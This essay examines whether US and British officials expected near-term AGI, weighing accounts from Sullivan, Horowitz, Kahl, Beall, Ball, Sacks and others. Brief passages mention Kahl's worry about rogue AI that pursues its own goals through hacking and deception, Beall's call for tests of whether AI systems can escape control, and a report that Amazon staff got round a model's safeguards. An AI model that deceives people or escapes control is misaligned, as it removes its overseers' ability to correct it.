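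The reporter, Tina Nguyen, wrote those last words. Sullivan's quoted answers do not mention AGI. He did confirm that there was an exercise when he said its planners had never considered that a later administration might loosen the controls on selling advanced chips to China. He called this perhaps "a failure of imagination on my part". People rarely invent their own failures, so the exercise almost certainly happened and almost certainly dealt with competition against China. Only the participants know whether it included AGI and, if so, whether AGI was a main branch or an aside.

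Including AGI in an exercise would not show that anyone expected it, because players have to act as though AGI is within reach, whatever they think themselves. Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a similar game in Paris, where twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers played out a race to AGI between the US and China, set in 2026.

### Eight worlds and no favourite

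In January 2026 Sullivan set out his thinking more formally in Foreign Affairs, with Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the government. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that confident advice about AI rests on hidden assumptions about three questions:

- whether progress will accelerate towards superintelligence or remain "bounded and jagged", meaning impressive but uneven and eventually limited;
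- whether rivals can copy a breakthrough easily;
- whether China is really racing for the frontier.

Two possible answers to each question give eight worlds.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | What the United States would face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | An arms race, perhaps with a new Manhattan Project |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | A period alone at the top |
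| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Proliferation to many states and groups |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief lead that others soon erase |
| Five | Bounded and jagged | Hard | Racing | A long contest over innovation |
| Six | Bounded and jagged | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable lead |
| Seven | Bounded and jagged | Easy | Racing | A race to spread its systems abroad |
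| Eight | Bounded and jagged | Easy | Not racing | Something like the contest over 5G networks |

Four of the eight worlds contain superintelligence, but Sullivan and Feldman do not treat the eight as equally likely. They advise policymakers to treat the world they consider most probable as their base case and to hedge against the worst of the others. Sullivan and Feldman write that Washington "does not need another prediction about the AI age", and they don't name their own base case or give dates.

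Their framework also has no separate category for AGI in the ordinary sense. They define superintelligence as AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself. A system that did almost any office job about as well as a competent employee, and then stopped improving for a decade, would meet the common definition of AGI but fall between their two categories. So the essay doesn't show whether or when Sullivan expects AGI.

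Sullivan and Feldman recommend that the NSC test American policy against all eight worlds, and that the intelligence agencies track signs of movement along the three axes and keep updating the odds. The proposal may be a sign that this work was not routine during the four years Sullivan ran the NSC staff. He may instead think that his successors have dropped the practice, but his complaint to Schneider about hidden assumptions makes that less likely.

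Sullivan was equally careful on CNN's *Amanpour* on 9 February 2026, when Walter Isaacson asked him about World One, which Isaacson called "maybe the most likely" of the eight. Sullivan explained it without agreeing with that assessment. He said that many people, including the heads of major American labs, "would say, this is the world we're living in". Asked later about robots and other physical machines, he described the dispute over whether large language models can lead to everything else or will reach a natural limit. He said he was in no position to judge between brilliant people, and that the country should bet on both.

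Sullivan's next Foreign Affairs essay gives little sign that he had since become convinced superintelligence was imminent. *The Tech High Ground* (Sullivan 2026) opens by calling technology the central front in the competition with China, and introduces AI as one of several frontier sectors, alongside semiconductors and biotechnology.

Over about a year and in front of quite different audiences, Sullivan has refused to make a forecast, which makes it more likely that he really is undecided. His refusal also limits his value as a witness. He can say that officials at his level took the possibility of near-term AGI seriously, but he has given no sign that they ever expected it.

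### Where Sullivan and Buchanan agree

Sullivan and Buchanan probably did not arrive at some of their shared arguments independently. On CNN, Sullivan argued that safety rules can speed up a technology, citing early railways, where trains could not run fast until there were common standards for signals and track. Buchanan told Klein that he and others had made the same comparison to Biden. Both men also often say that AI is unusual among world-changing technologies because the government had so little to do with creating it. These sound like arguments that circulated within the Biden White House, so their agreement is little additional evidence.

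Their accounts of DeepSeek support each other more usefully. Sullivan told CNN that his team had followed the Chinese company for well over a year before its famous model came out and had regularly sent him memos about it. That timing fits Buchanan's dates. This shows that a principal did receive written reports on AI progress. The memos should still exist, and historians may one day check whether they covered AGI or only a foreign competitor.

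Sullivan's recollection also casts some doubt on Andreessen's description of the administration. He told Axios that his own conversation with Andreessen had a very different tone. As he remembered it, Andreessen urged him to think about the benefits of having the world run on American AI as well as about the dangers, which Sullivan considered "a very fair point". He did not say whether this was one of the May 2024 meetings, so both men may be describing real conversations.

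### Biden and the rest of the "high command"

Axios also reported that unnamed officials in what it called Biden's "high command" were unusually blunt in private that every move on AI was meant to keep China from getting there first. They had concerns about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but "nothing else matters, they basically said". That is the journalists' summary, and it may hide differences among an unknown number of officials. The columnists also wrote that nobody they knew in a position of power in AI or government disagreed with Sullivan about the stakes, which may partly reflect whom they knew.

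If the summary is roughly right, the main belief among top officials was about China. A government can want to stay ahead in AI for the same reasons it wants better submarines, without thinking that AGI is near. The two views are easily confused because people who want to beat China to the best AI often talk as though the race had a finishing line. Sullivan told Labenz that the United States should keep chips from China to avoid giving a competitor the means to build military and intelligence advantages. He added that if AGI was coming, he would like America to win that race too.

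He was more critical of Congress than of his own colleagues. Some members understood how transformative AI would be, he told The Cognitive Revolution, but most bills, hearings and public statements lacked the urgency the subject needed. He expected lawmakers to act only after real damage, such as a catastrophe or widespread job losses. After the recording, according to Labenz, he asked people worried about AI to describe their worst scenarios as concretely as possible, so that those in power would have clear threats to plan against.

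Biden's most direct act on the long-term dangers of AI was to affirm jointly with Xi Jinping, in November 2024, that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Sullivan, 2026, *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*). Sullivan and his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, had prepared the way for talks on AI risk, and the two governments had held a first session in Geneva earlier that year. Sullivan told CNN that this simple statement had taken nearly a year to negotiate. The agreement doesn't show when either president expected more capable AI, because it would have been reckless to give that decision even to the AI of 2024.

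## Defence and intelligence officials, and those who doubted

Former defence officials disagree about AGI much more sharply than Buchanan and Sullivan do. One thinks Washington may have until about 2028 to prepare for it, while another, Michael Horowitz, thinks Washington is chasing a myth. In government, Horowitz worked on what new technology could do for the armed forces. He was a deputy assistant secretary of defense from 2022 to 2024 and ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, according to Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026).

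### The argument that AGI is a distraction

Horowitz set out his case in Foreign Affairs in 2025 with Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Their essay, *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, defines AGI as a system that can match or exceed human cognition, including the ability to learn new things. They think Washington has begun to treat AGI as the finish line of a winner-take-all race with China.

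They objected that researchers couldn't agree on what AGI means, and so couldn't agree on what would count as reaching it. They also doubted that it was close. They wrote that the best language models still had many of the problems seen in 2022, such as shallow reasoning, no long-term memory and a tendency to make things up. They saw OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, as a normal improvement rather than a breakthrough.

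The rest of the argument would hold even if they were wrong about that. Inventions change the world only as people adopt them, which usually takes decades. Alessandro Volta built the first battery in 1799 and Nikola Tesla developed alternating current in the late 1880s, yet most homes didn't have a power outlet until many years later. No inventor or country captured the whole market for electricity. If AI spreads the same way, the advantage will go to whoever uses it best, and Horowitz and Kahn think China is concentrating on putting AI to use. Its AI Plus Initiative aims for widespread use across industries by 2027.

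They conclude that the United States should mainly aim to put existing AI into use quickly. They want training for public employees, better data systems and billions of dollars of procurement, especially for the Pentagon. They don't want officials to stop thinking about AGI, and they accept that spending on research, chips and electricity helps both aims.

Their evidence for slow adoption is fairly good. They cite estimates that more than 80 per cent of AI projects fail to deliver results, and industry surveys in which 88 per cent of pilot projects never reach production. But they never show the cost named in their title. They don't name a single programme that lost money or staff because officials were preoccupied with AGI. They blame slow government adoption on decades of siloed data and slow bureaucracy, problems that would exist without any interest in AGI.

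The essay was not just a reaction to GPT-5. Horowitz and Kahn had already argued in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), published about six weeks before the model came out, that comparing AI to nuclear weapons inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

### What those who would prepare can answer

The objection that AGI has no definition is the easiest to answer, because a government can plan for specific abilities without using the term. Participants in a discussion summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) suggested watching for systems that can automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods, or shape military outcomes. Their estimates of when AGI would arrive varied widely, but several noted that experts were forecasting an earlier arrival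 than before, and thought this strengthened the case for planning early.

The history of electricity is a better argument, but AGI may spread differently. Electricity could not wire houses or train electricians, whereas a system able to do almost any cognitive task could write the software that connects it to an old database, draft the contract and teach the staff. It might therefore spread much faster than earlier inventions did. Laws, budgets and the need to build physical things would still slow it down. The two sides probably disagree mainly about how much, which the history of earlier technologies can't settle.

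Sullivan and Feldman argue that the choice between frontier spending and adoption depends on how AI progresses. If progress results in superintelligence, even a narrow lead could be decisive, and enormous spending at the frontier makes sense. If progress is uneven and eventually hits limits, adoption should come first. Horowitz and Kahn give the right advice for the second case and justify it by arguing that the first is unlikely, but an unlikely outcome can still be worth planning for.

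Mark Beall, who worked in the Pentagon during Trump's first term, distinguished preparing for AGI from racing towards it in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk dated 31 May 2025, some months before the Foreign Affairs essay. He said America should win its race with China for economic and military power, but that no country can win a separate race between humanity and its own creations. For the second race, he wanted classified tests of whether AI systems can escape control, more openness between the labs and the government, and eventually a treaty with China.

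None of this obviously conflicts with teaching civil servants to use a chatbot. Beall also wants the Pentagon to adopt AI much faster, so he and Horowitz agree on that. They would compete for money only over Beall's larger ideas, such as funding research on AI control at the level of the Manhattan Project.

Horowitz and Kahn's technical evidence has held up less well than their history. If OpenAI's 2026 claims about its Astra model's results in mathematics and cyber operations are correct, "shallow reasoning" is a poor description of the best systems. Those results would provide little evidence about memory or learning on the job, and none about whether a large bureaucracy can put such a model to use.

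### Horowitz as a witness

Nearly everything in Horowitz and Kahn's essay is opinion about AGI, but they come closer to testimony in one sentence, where they write that Biden officials issued executive orders regulating AI partly because they were concerned that AGI was on the horizon. This supports Buchanan's account of why the administration acted, and it comes from someone who thinks the concern was misplaced. But Horowitz and Kahn give no source and don't say which orders they mean, and Horowitz worked at the Pentagon, while White House staff drafted the orders. They also had a reason to make the claim, since their essay would have little point if nobody in power had taken AGI seriously.

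The other believers they quote are mostly in Congress. Senator Richard Blumenthal said at a hearing in September 2024 that the latest prediction for AGI was one to three years. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill that would require the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on AGI. The bill weakly suggests that the Pentagon didn't already have such a committee, since Rounds would have had less reason to write it if it did.

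Horowitz said more about the Pentagon in early 2025, in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, and was less sure of himself there. He said of Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who expects AGI soon, that he was "not saying he's necessarily wrong". He was more confident that AGI would not arrive at one identifiable moment, because people keep changing what counts as AGI. Once a machine can do something, they call it programming. He thought people could still be arguing in fifteen years about whether AGI existed.

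Horowitz later co-edited *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers he would be unlikely to have taken on if he thought the subject had no substance. Its introduction describes humanity as approaching the technological capacity to develop AGI, which is hard to reconcile with the line "Racing toward a myth is not sound policy" in the Foreign Affairs essay. He is probably unsure when AGI will come and confident that there will be no finish line, rather than expecting it never to come.

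Horowitz said of his former colleagues that armed forces were underestimating how quickly AI would advance. He was talking about autonomous aircraft, not AGI, so his remark doesn't report anyone's AGI timeline, but it is still informative. Shashank Joshi, the Economist's defence editor, had just told him that Britain's Royal Air Force did not think an autonomous fighter would be viable before 2040. An air force that expected machines to match people at almost everything by 2030 would be unlikely to plan for 2040 unless it thought the obstacle was building the aircraft. Horowitz acknowledged that military planners might be right about how long building it takes.

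The same interview includes a remark by Bill LaPlante, the Pentagon's top acquisition official under Biden, about people pitching new weapons. "Don't tell me it's got AI and Quantum in it," he said. "I don't care." He wanted to know when a system would go into production and how much each one would cost. Horowitz said LaPlante "thinks that it's still 1995".

LaPlante was impatient with sales talk, and he could have held any view about AGI. But he had far more influence than Horowitz over what the department bought, and nothing in the remark suggests that he expected AI to upend warfare within a few years. Horowitz, who was on the other side of that argument, had helped to drive Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly, and he admitted that this biased him.

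Horowitz also warned outsiders that it is hubris to think nobody in the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies or the State Department has had their idea. Usually somebody inside wants the same thing and is losing the argument. The same is probably true of AGI. In an organisation as large as the Pentagon, some people must have expected it within five years, so finding one of them would prove very little. The important question is whether they could change a budget, and Horowitz's account suggests that even people making much more modest claims about AI found this very hard.

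### Colin Kahl's five years

Colin Kahl, who outranked Horowitz, was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration. In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*, a podcast interview published on 21 November 2025, he told Christopher Chivvis of the Carnegie Endowment that AGI most commonly means AI as smart as the smartest humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. This is a higher bar than the usual definition.

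Kahl gave no date for AGI. His closest statement was about rogue AI, meaning powerful systems that pursue their own goals instead of ours. He did not think AI had reached that point, because it was not yet capable enough or connected to enough of the world, but he said it could be a serious concern "within a five-year timeframe", or by about the end of 2030. This is a personal forecast about a danger, and it does not imply AGI by then, because a system could be dangerously good at hacking and deception while remaining well short of the smartest humans at most other things.

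He worries that his daughter, 14, and son, 10, will never be smarter than AI, which suggests that he expects a lot from it. But his most pressing worry was a catastrophic cyber attack, and his examples of that danger were coding tools already on sale.

Kahl also rejected the idea of a single race. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, he and Jim Mitre call the picture of a sprint to AGI "dangerously incomplete" and describe at least five races with China, including one to bring AI into national security organisations. Kahl told Chivvis that China had installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024 and the United States about 35,000, but that about three-quarters of the world's most advanced computing power for AI was in America or run by American companies. His view is close to Horowitz and Kahn's, though he worries more about catastrophe. The agreement is not wholly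 independent, since Mitre and Horowitz together edited the collection on the AGI race.

All of this is Kahl's own opinion. He did not say in the interview what the defense secretary, the generals or his own staff had believed about AGI. When the Biden administration's attempts to discuss AI risk with China came up, he referred Chivvis to people who had taken part, naming Sullivan, Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra. Kahl said it took years to get China to agree that humans should control nuclear launches, but Sullivan, who was involved, said the negotiation took nearly a year.

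### Beall's warning that Washington was not listening

Beall is the clearest believer in near-term AGI among the former defence officials. In his May 2025 talk he said America had perhaps three years, or 1,000 days, before an irreversible choice about AGI, which puts the deadline in late February 2028. He didn't quite predict that AGI would exist by then, and elsewhere in the talk he discussed what Trump might have to do "if" it arrived during his administration.

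He said many in Washington "are simply unaware of or discount the possibility" that AGI could come soon. He partly blamed those who worried most about AGI, some of whom had thought that telling the government about it would only speed up the race.

This seems to contradict Horowitz and Kahn, who call AGI a hot topic in Washington. Each description suits the advice it supports. Beall's call for technologists to take government jobs depended on a government that did not understand AGI, while Horowitz and Kahn's advice depended on one that was obsessed with it. Both descriptions can be partly true, because a few senators can talk about AGI constantly while most of their colleagues ignore it. Sullivan's complaint that most lawmakers lacked urgency supports Beall's description, at least of Congress.

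Beall's account is not entirely consistent either. He also said that many people he talked to in Congress, industry and the last two administrations had given up and were saying that nobody could stop the race. People who thought AGI was fantasy would have no reason to despair about stopping the race. He may have been describing different groups, or more officials may have taken the possibility of AGI seriously than his main message implied.

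He recalled watching Xi Jinping's New Year address from his Pentagon office in 2018 and noticing *The Master Algorithm*, a book about machine learning, on the shelf behind Xi. He said this showed the department's leadership what was at stake. In this account, officials took AI seriously as a field of competition years before ChatGPT, but he did not say when they expected AGI.

*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2026 essay on the Marine Corps University's website, similarly says that until recently military experts and foreign policy specialists could snort at people who warned about AGI. This is a general impression of how strategists behaved, but it fits Beall's complaint better than the idea that the government knew.

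### Accounts that are about AI in general

Richard Danzig, secretary of the navy under Bill Clinton, argued in a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, that the national security establishment adapts too slowly and is unprepared for AI, and that America needs to "get out of bed". He thought it was a mistake to rely on a future "messianic" AGI. Horowitz and Kahn fear that officials will rush after AGI, whereas Danzig fears that they will wait for it. He left office more than two decades before ChatGPT, so he speaks about the establishment as an experienced outsider.

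Chhabra also spoke after leaving government, on a panel published as the Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code*. He said that people had not thought enough about how the military might use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and that the labs should work on this with the Defense Department. He was by then speaking as part of the labs, and his comments were about using current technology, so they should not count as evidence that he or anyone he worked with expected AGI soon.

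Horowitz, Kahl, Beall and Danzig all held defence posts, and their accounts do not establish what the CIA or the National Security Agency expected. Intelligence analysts may have seen more of China's plans than any of the four, but they face the strictest secrecy rules.

### Why a department might see it differently

The Pentagon and the White House may differ partly because White House staff who think AGI is near can draft an export rule or an executive order, while the Pentagon mostly has to buy things. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that a military service waits at least two years between deciding to invest in a technology and receiving the money. When Congress fails to pass a budget, new programmes can't start. To move about 0.05 per cent of the defence budget, less than a billion dollars, for the first part of Replicator, officials had to give Congress more than 40 briefings. On Beall's timetable,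 a service that decided to act on the day of his talk would have had its money for less than a year before time ran out.

Defence officials also have a long history with machines that make some of their own decisions. Kahl described an anti-radar missile that a pilot can fire before any enemy radar is switched on. It circles until it detects one, then attacks. His office drafted the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires human oversight and judgement. He thinks the important question about any such weapon is how far its users can trust it to do what they intended. People used to that question may well see AI as a series of components to test. Horowitz remembers when everyone in Washington who cared about military AI could fit into a small conference room, and he has since seen many promises about AI fulfilled late or in a different form.

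The Pentagon's duties also differ from the White House's. It has to be ready for a war over Taiwan that could start before AGI exists, so a cheap drone available soon may be more useful to it than a forecast of AGI. A lack of AGI planning there is therefore weaker evidence of disbelief than it would be in the White House. Aircraft for the 2040s are a better test, because they take so long to build that the services must decide now how much the machines will be able to do. If the Pentagon's leaders had expected AGI by 2029, those designs should reflect it.

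## Officials who have left the second Trump administration

Dean Ball has given the fullest account so far of what people in the second Trump White House believed about AGI. He joined OSTP in mid-April 2025 and announced on 11 August that he had stepped down, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. His first long interview came out soon afterwards. Rozenshtein and Ball (2025), in *Scaling Laws*, covered similar ground on 14 August, and the Statecraft interview followed some weeks later. He was describing events only weeks or months old, so there was little time for hindsight to distort his account.

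He said he was leaving because his first child was due in a few months and because he was better at writing policy than at getting agencies to carry it out. He denied any disagreement with the administration, so he had no obvious grudge when he gave these interviews. But he still had friends working there, and he praised his former colleagues warmly.

### Ball's own forecast

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, Nathan Labenz asked Ball how "AGI pilled" different parts of the government were, starting with Ball himself. Ball called AGI a nebulous idea. He said true AGI would have to be as flexible as a person and learn from as few examples, and he doubted anyone was especially close to it.

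Ball compared human thought to a bird, which can land on a particular branch using very little energy. An aeroplane is clumsier and needs a runway, but it is extremely useful. He expected AI companies to build a "cognitive Boeing 737" sometime between 2027 and 2030, a view he said he held with high conviction. He called the disappointment over the newly released GPT-5 "kind of nuts".

Whether Ball's prediction counts as a forecast of near-term AGI depends on the definition of AGI. A machine that did almost any cognitive task in its own clumsy way would meet the common definition but not his. Either way, the prediction is a personal one. He had been optimistic about deep learning, the technique behind current AI, since 2015, so it is poor evidence of anything he learned in the White House.

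### "A good number" on each side

Ball said a good number of people in the administration were convinced that AI would be "super transformative", while a good number of others expected it to peter out or prove to be hype. He found it hard to estimate the proportions, because the people he worked with were probably more likely than most to share his outlook. In the transcript, he starts to say that these colleagues expected AGI to be transformative, then changes "AGI" to "AI".

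Ball's admission that not everyone in the building shared his view makes his account more believable, because many of Labenz's listeners would have liked to hear that everyone did. It also makes the account less informative, because it establishes only that some colleagues shared his view, others didn't, and both groups were large enough for one staff member to notice within four months. Ball also said that taking AGI seriously meant different things to different people, and that some colleagues understood the idea intellectually without feeling what it would change.

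Ball was more definite that AI was the president's top technology priority, and said this came "right down from the president". When Labenz asked what Trump himself thought about AI, Ball talked about Trump's instinct for deregulation and his positions on copyright and state laws, but did not mention AGI.

Ball called the United Arab Emirates the most "AGI-pilled" country in the world, referring to its government. He said this while defending a deal he had worked on to build large data centres there with American chips, so he had reason to flatter a partner. But he had not said anything similar about his own government when Labenz asked him about it directly.

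He did see opinion changing on the American right. A year earlier, he said, many conservatives would have dismissed worries about controlling AI as "lefty doomer stuff". Then some began to worry about chatbots with left-wing values, which led them to ask how anyone can know what values a model has or whether it will do what its owners want. People can ask this without expecting AGI soon, or at all.

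### Ten days, or until January 2029

Labenz also asked whether officials built explicit timelines into their planning, such as a 25 per cent chance that Anthropic's Dario Amodei was right and mass unemployment would begin by 2027. Ball replied that the White House was certain of one timeline, the end of the president's term on 20 January 2029, which coincided with many forecasts for AI. The default target for data-centre electricity was somewhere between 2028 and 2030.

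Ball then conceded that he couldn't say what timelines people would have used if the two dates had not matched. Staff who thought AGI was a fantasy would also have wanted their power plants approved before the president left office, so the 2029 date provides almost no evidence about AGI. Ball didn't describe any contingency plan of the kind Labenz had in mind.

When he told Statecraft that the chief of staff's "event horizon is like 10 days," he was explaining why influence in the White House goes to whoever can give useful advice immediately. This remark was not about AGI either. It is compatible with plans that run to 2029, because a chief of staff has to get the president through the next two weeks while others draft strategy.

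Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that staff in his position had no time to develop new ideas on the job and had to arrive with them nearly finished. By late April, two or three weeks after he started, the AI Action Plan was already between two-thirds and three-quarters complete. The plan's assumptions about the future probably reflect what its drafters already believed more than any debate inside the White House.

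Labenz also asked whether beliefs about AI had influenced other areas of policy, and whether anyone had argued that AI would produce enough growth to pay off the federal debt. Ball said he had thought of this argument but had never heard anyone make it. Labenz then asked about a new deal for workers, such as the four-day week that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed. Ball said such ideas were not gaining support because nobody knew how severe the disruption to jobs would be or where it would fall.

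Immigration was the one exception. Ball had heard people object that it made little sense to say the country needed many more workers if it was about to automate much of the work.

If senior officials had expected machines to do most office work by 2029, they would have been very tempted to make the argument about the debt, since the administration had just backed a bill that critics expected to increase the debt. Ball never heard that argument, which is modest evidence that few people thought this way, but he was not a budget official and may have missed the meetings where it would have come up.

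### No briefing on an AGI road map

Buchanan said the labs had told the Biden White House that powerful AI was coming sooner than officials there thought. By contrast, Ball said that when he was a staff member, companies shared nonpublic information, but there was never a meeting where "they come in and say, here's our AGI road map". He thought the companies were cautious because government employees are not known for keeping secrets.

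Ball said that in some ways he had known more about the labs before he joined the government, although he admitted he hadn't thought hard about whether this was true. His friends among the labs' researchers became more nervous about talking to him once he had a government email address, and wanted their companies' policy staff in the room. The policy staff preferred to follow a script. At one briefing, a well-known researcher began answering Ball's technical questions at length, which made the researcher's colleagues visibly uncomfortable.

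Both accounts can be accurate, since a company can warn that AI is coming fast without showing anyone its plans. But Ball's account makes it less likely that White House staff had much better evidence about AGI than a well-connected outsider. He told Statecraft that he had barely worked with the intelligence agencies. When Labenz asked which developments could disrupt the whole field, Ball declined to answer because some of what he knew came from analysis he thought should stay private. Labenz's example was a leap in chip manufacturing, so that analysis may well have concerned hardware.

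Ball used AI more than the Biden officials said they had. He said the White House does not allow language models on its computers, for reasons connected with the Presidential Records Act. He would describe an idea to a model in general terms, never showing it the text of the plan, and ask it to play the officials who would object, such as a veteran lawyer at the communications regulator.

### Who wrote the AI Action Plan

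How much weight Ball's account deserves depends partly on how close he was to the decisions, which some officials have disputed since 2026. He told Statecraft that OSTP was responsible for writing the plan and that for most of the process "I personally held the pen". He sent each agency only the parts that concerned it, which he compared to running 20 to 40 separate consultations at once. Offices inside the White House saw the whole draft about a month before publication. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he was not the plan's only author and that many people had contributed a lot.

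In June 2026 Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead a new team called Strategic Futures. He told Axios that "many of the key breakthroughs on the path to transformative AI" had happened there (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*). He started in July and was soon arguing on X with people in and around the administration. He had predicted that the administration would end up discouraging American companies from using Chinese AI models by making the models a regulatory risk. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, meaning rules that would protect his new employer from competition. Ball replied that he had not been recommending the idea. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, called him the AI industry's "supreme village idiot", according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball*.

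The New York Post then reported that three unnamed White House officials accused Ball of exaggerating his role in the plan. They described him as a junior-to-mid-level analyst whose ideas colleagues regularly ignored, according to a summary by SmarterX, a company that advises businesses on AI. One official called him "at best a nuisance, and at worst irrelevant". Ball responded to the criticism with jokes.

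The officials had motives to belittle Ball whether or not he wrote the plan. The opening of the Post's story, as it appears in Ground News' *OpenAI Strategist Dean Ball Argues Frontier AI Labs Must Counterbalance State Power*, is mainly a warning that OpenAI had put its relationship with the government at risk by hiring him. Ball had also given the administration reasons to dislike him. In February he had called the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic "a psychotic power grab", and in an essay on 26 June he wrote that nobody he knew in the administration had any experience of working on frontier AI. The officials made the charge nearly a year after he had described his role in public. Because they were anonymous, readers can't tell whether any of them saw the drafting.

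Ball has an obvious interest too, since his reputation rests heavily on the plan. The reports that support him are not fully independent, because journalists may have relied on his own description or on each other's. Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?* calls him the plan's primary author, but it was published after he had described himself in similar terms for months. MeriTalk's statement that he "played a large role" is more useful because it dates from the week he left, before any quarrel.

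Ball's version of the drafting is probably right. OSTP had 25 or 30 people when he left, and in an office that small even a mid-level adviser could write a major document. People at many agencies had received drafts and could have contradicted him. A statement from Michael Kratsios, who ran the office, would be better evidence than anything either side has offered.

The officials may still be right that colleagues ignored many of his ideas, because a person can draft a document and have little say over decisions. If they are right, his account of a split over AGI describes the staff around him and perhaps nobody above them. But he had already said that his contacts were unrepresentative, and the complaints reported by SmarterX are not about his description of what colleagues believed.

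The plan would reveal little about AGI even if Ball had written all of it. He described it to Labenz as a to-do list that agencies could start on at once. He also said the government should not pretend to answer the biggest questions about AI, because it couldn't. Some of the plan's more than 90 recommendations concern research into how models work and how to control them, which would be worth doing on almost any timeline.

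### David Sacks before and after March 2026

Sacks, who was much closer to Trump than Ball was, argued in an August 2025 post on X that people who feared a rapid takeoff had been wrong to expect one leading model to improve itself and leave the others far behind. Instead, he wrote, the best models were performing at similar levels and their makers kept overtaking each other.

He said this while he was the president's main adviser on AI, so it is a contemporaneous record of his position. The administration's most prominent voice on the subject doubted near-term AGI, at least in public. His argument is weaker evidence against near-term AGI than it seems, because several evenly matched companies could all reach AGI within a few months of each other, and a close race in 2025 did not guarantee a close race in 2028.

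Sacks gave up the adviser's post in March 2026 and became co-chair of an advisory council. He is a difficult source because he has left the job but remains in the president's circle. In June, NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) still called him the "White House AI advisor". His public statements since leaving the post have defended policy, and an adviser who still needs access has little freedom to say that the White House got something wrong.

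According to the article, Sacks defended Trump's new executive order, which told the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies to work with AI companies so that important new models would not threaten national security. Sacks insisted that this was not an "FDA for AI", referring to the American regulator that approves medicines, because the order expressly ruled out a new licensing system. In his June essay, Ball called what appears to be the same order a "de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime", according to SmarterX.

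They disagree about what the government was doing, but both describe it as responding to the security risks of new models. An official could support such an order solely out of fear of hacking, so it does not show that Sacks had changed his mind about takeoff.

After Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and set off a new round of calls for AI regulation, Sacks suggested in September that the resignation was "orchestrated" and that the panic over AI was a political ploy that served the major companies (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). He had made a similar accusation against Ball in July.

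The year's events did not obviously change his view. His consistency makes hindsight bias unlikely, since he does not claim to have foreseen anything. But he also has a strong reason not to change his view. If he now called rapid takeoff a real danger, people would ask why he had dismissed it while advising the president.

### What Ball said after the alarms of 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, Ball was having drinks with a reporter in New York when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had to switch both off for all customers because the order barred foreigners from using them even inside the United States. According to Page (2026), in *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*, the department reportedly acted after the head of Amazon told the White House that his staff had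 got round Fable's safeguards. Ball told the reporter that a lot of "crazy and destabilizing" things might happen.

That month he also said that roughly 15 people were improvising the government's AI policy. *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports that he compared their response to the regulatory panic of 2023 and complained that it bypassed the civilian bodies that set technical standards. He feared that intelligence agencies would decide in secret who could use the best models.

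Ball had left government ten months earlier, so he was not describing events he had seen from the inside. His tone had changed a great deal since the summer of 2025, when he told Statecraft that the White House was a dynamic and congenial place to work. This may be because different people were in charge by 2026, or because he felt freer to criticise. He did not revise his account of 2025 in either of these criticisms, nor did he claim in them that his colleagues had expected a crisis like this one.

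Ball wrote in his June essay, according to SmarterX's summary, that the government brought in a technical expert to run its centre for testing AI and that senior officials fired that person within days. The expert is a potential witness, but after such a brief stay would have little to reveal about what the White House believed. The reasons for the dismissal might still show how welcome technical advice was.

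The testing centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. The new name shows that "superintelligence" is now an acceptable word in the administration, but it doesn't indicate when anyone there expects superintelligence to arrive.

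It will also make later accounts harder to judge. Officials who leave in 2027 or 2028 will have spent months hearing the word at work, and some may remember the White House as preparing for superintelligence from the start. Sacks's post and Ball's first interviews, all from the summer of 2025, are a useful check on such claims and describe a White House that was still undecided.

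## Accounts from Britain and other governments

British accounts go back to 2019, three years before ChatGPT. One comes from a former prime minister, Rishi Sunak, who can say what he thought in office, whereas Buchanan and Ball mostly had to infer what Biden and Trump thought. Most of the events took place at 10 Downing Street (No 10), where the prime minister lives and works with a fairly small staff. The civil service around it is usually called Whitehall.

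### Boris Johnson's No 10

Dominic Cummings was already worried about AGI when he became Johnson's chief adviser in July 2019. *Opportunity to work in Downing Street and influence UK*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, links to an essay on AGI safety he had published on his blog in March 2019. His later advertisement for staff opened with a quotation from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. In August 2021, nine months after he left the job, he discussed AI among other subjects in an interview with The Spectator, *'I'm plagued by worries of disaster'*.

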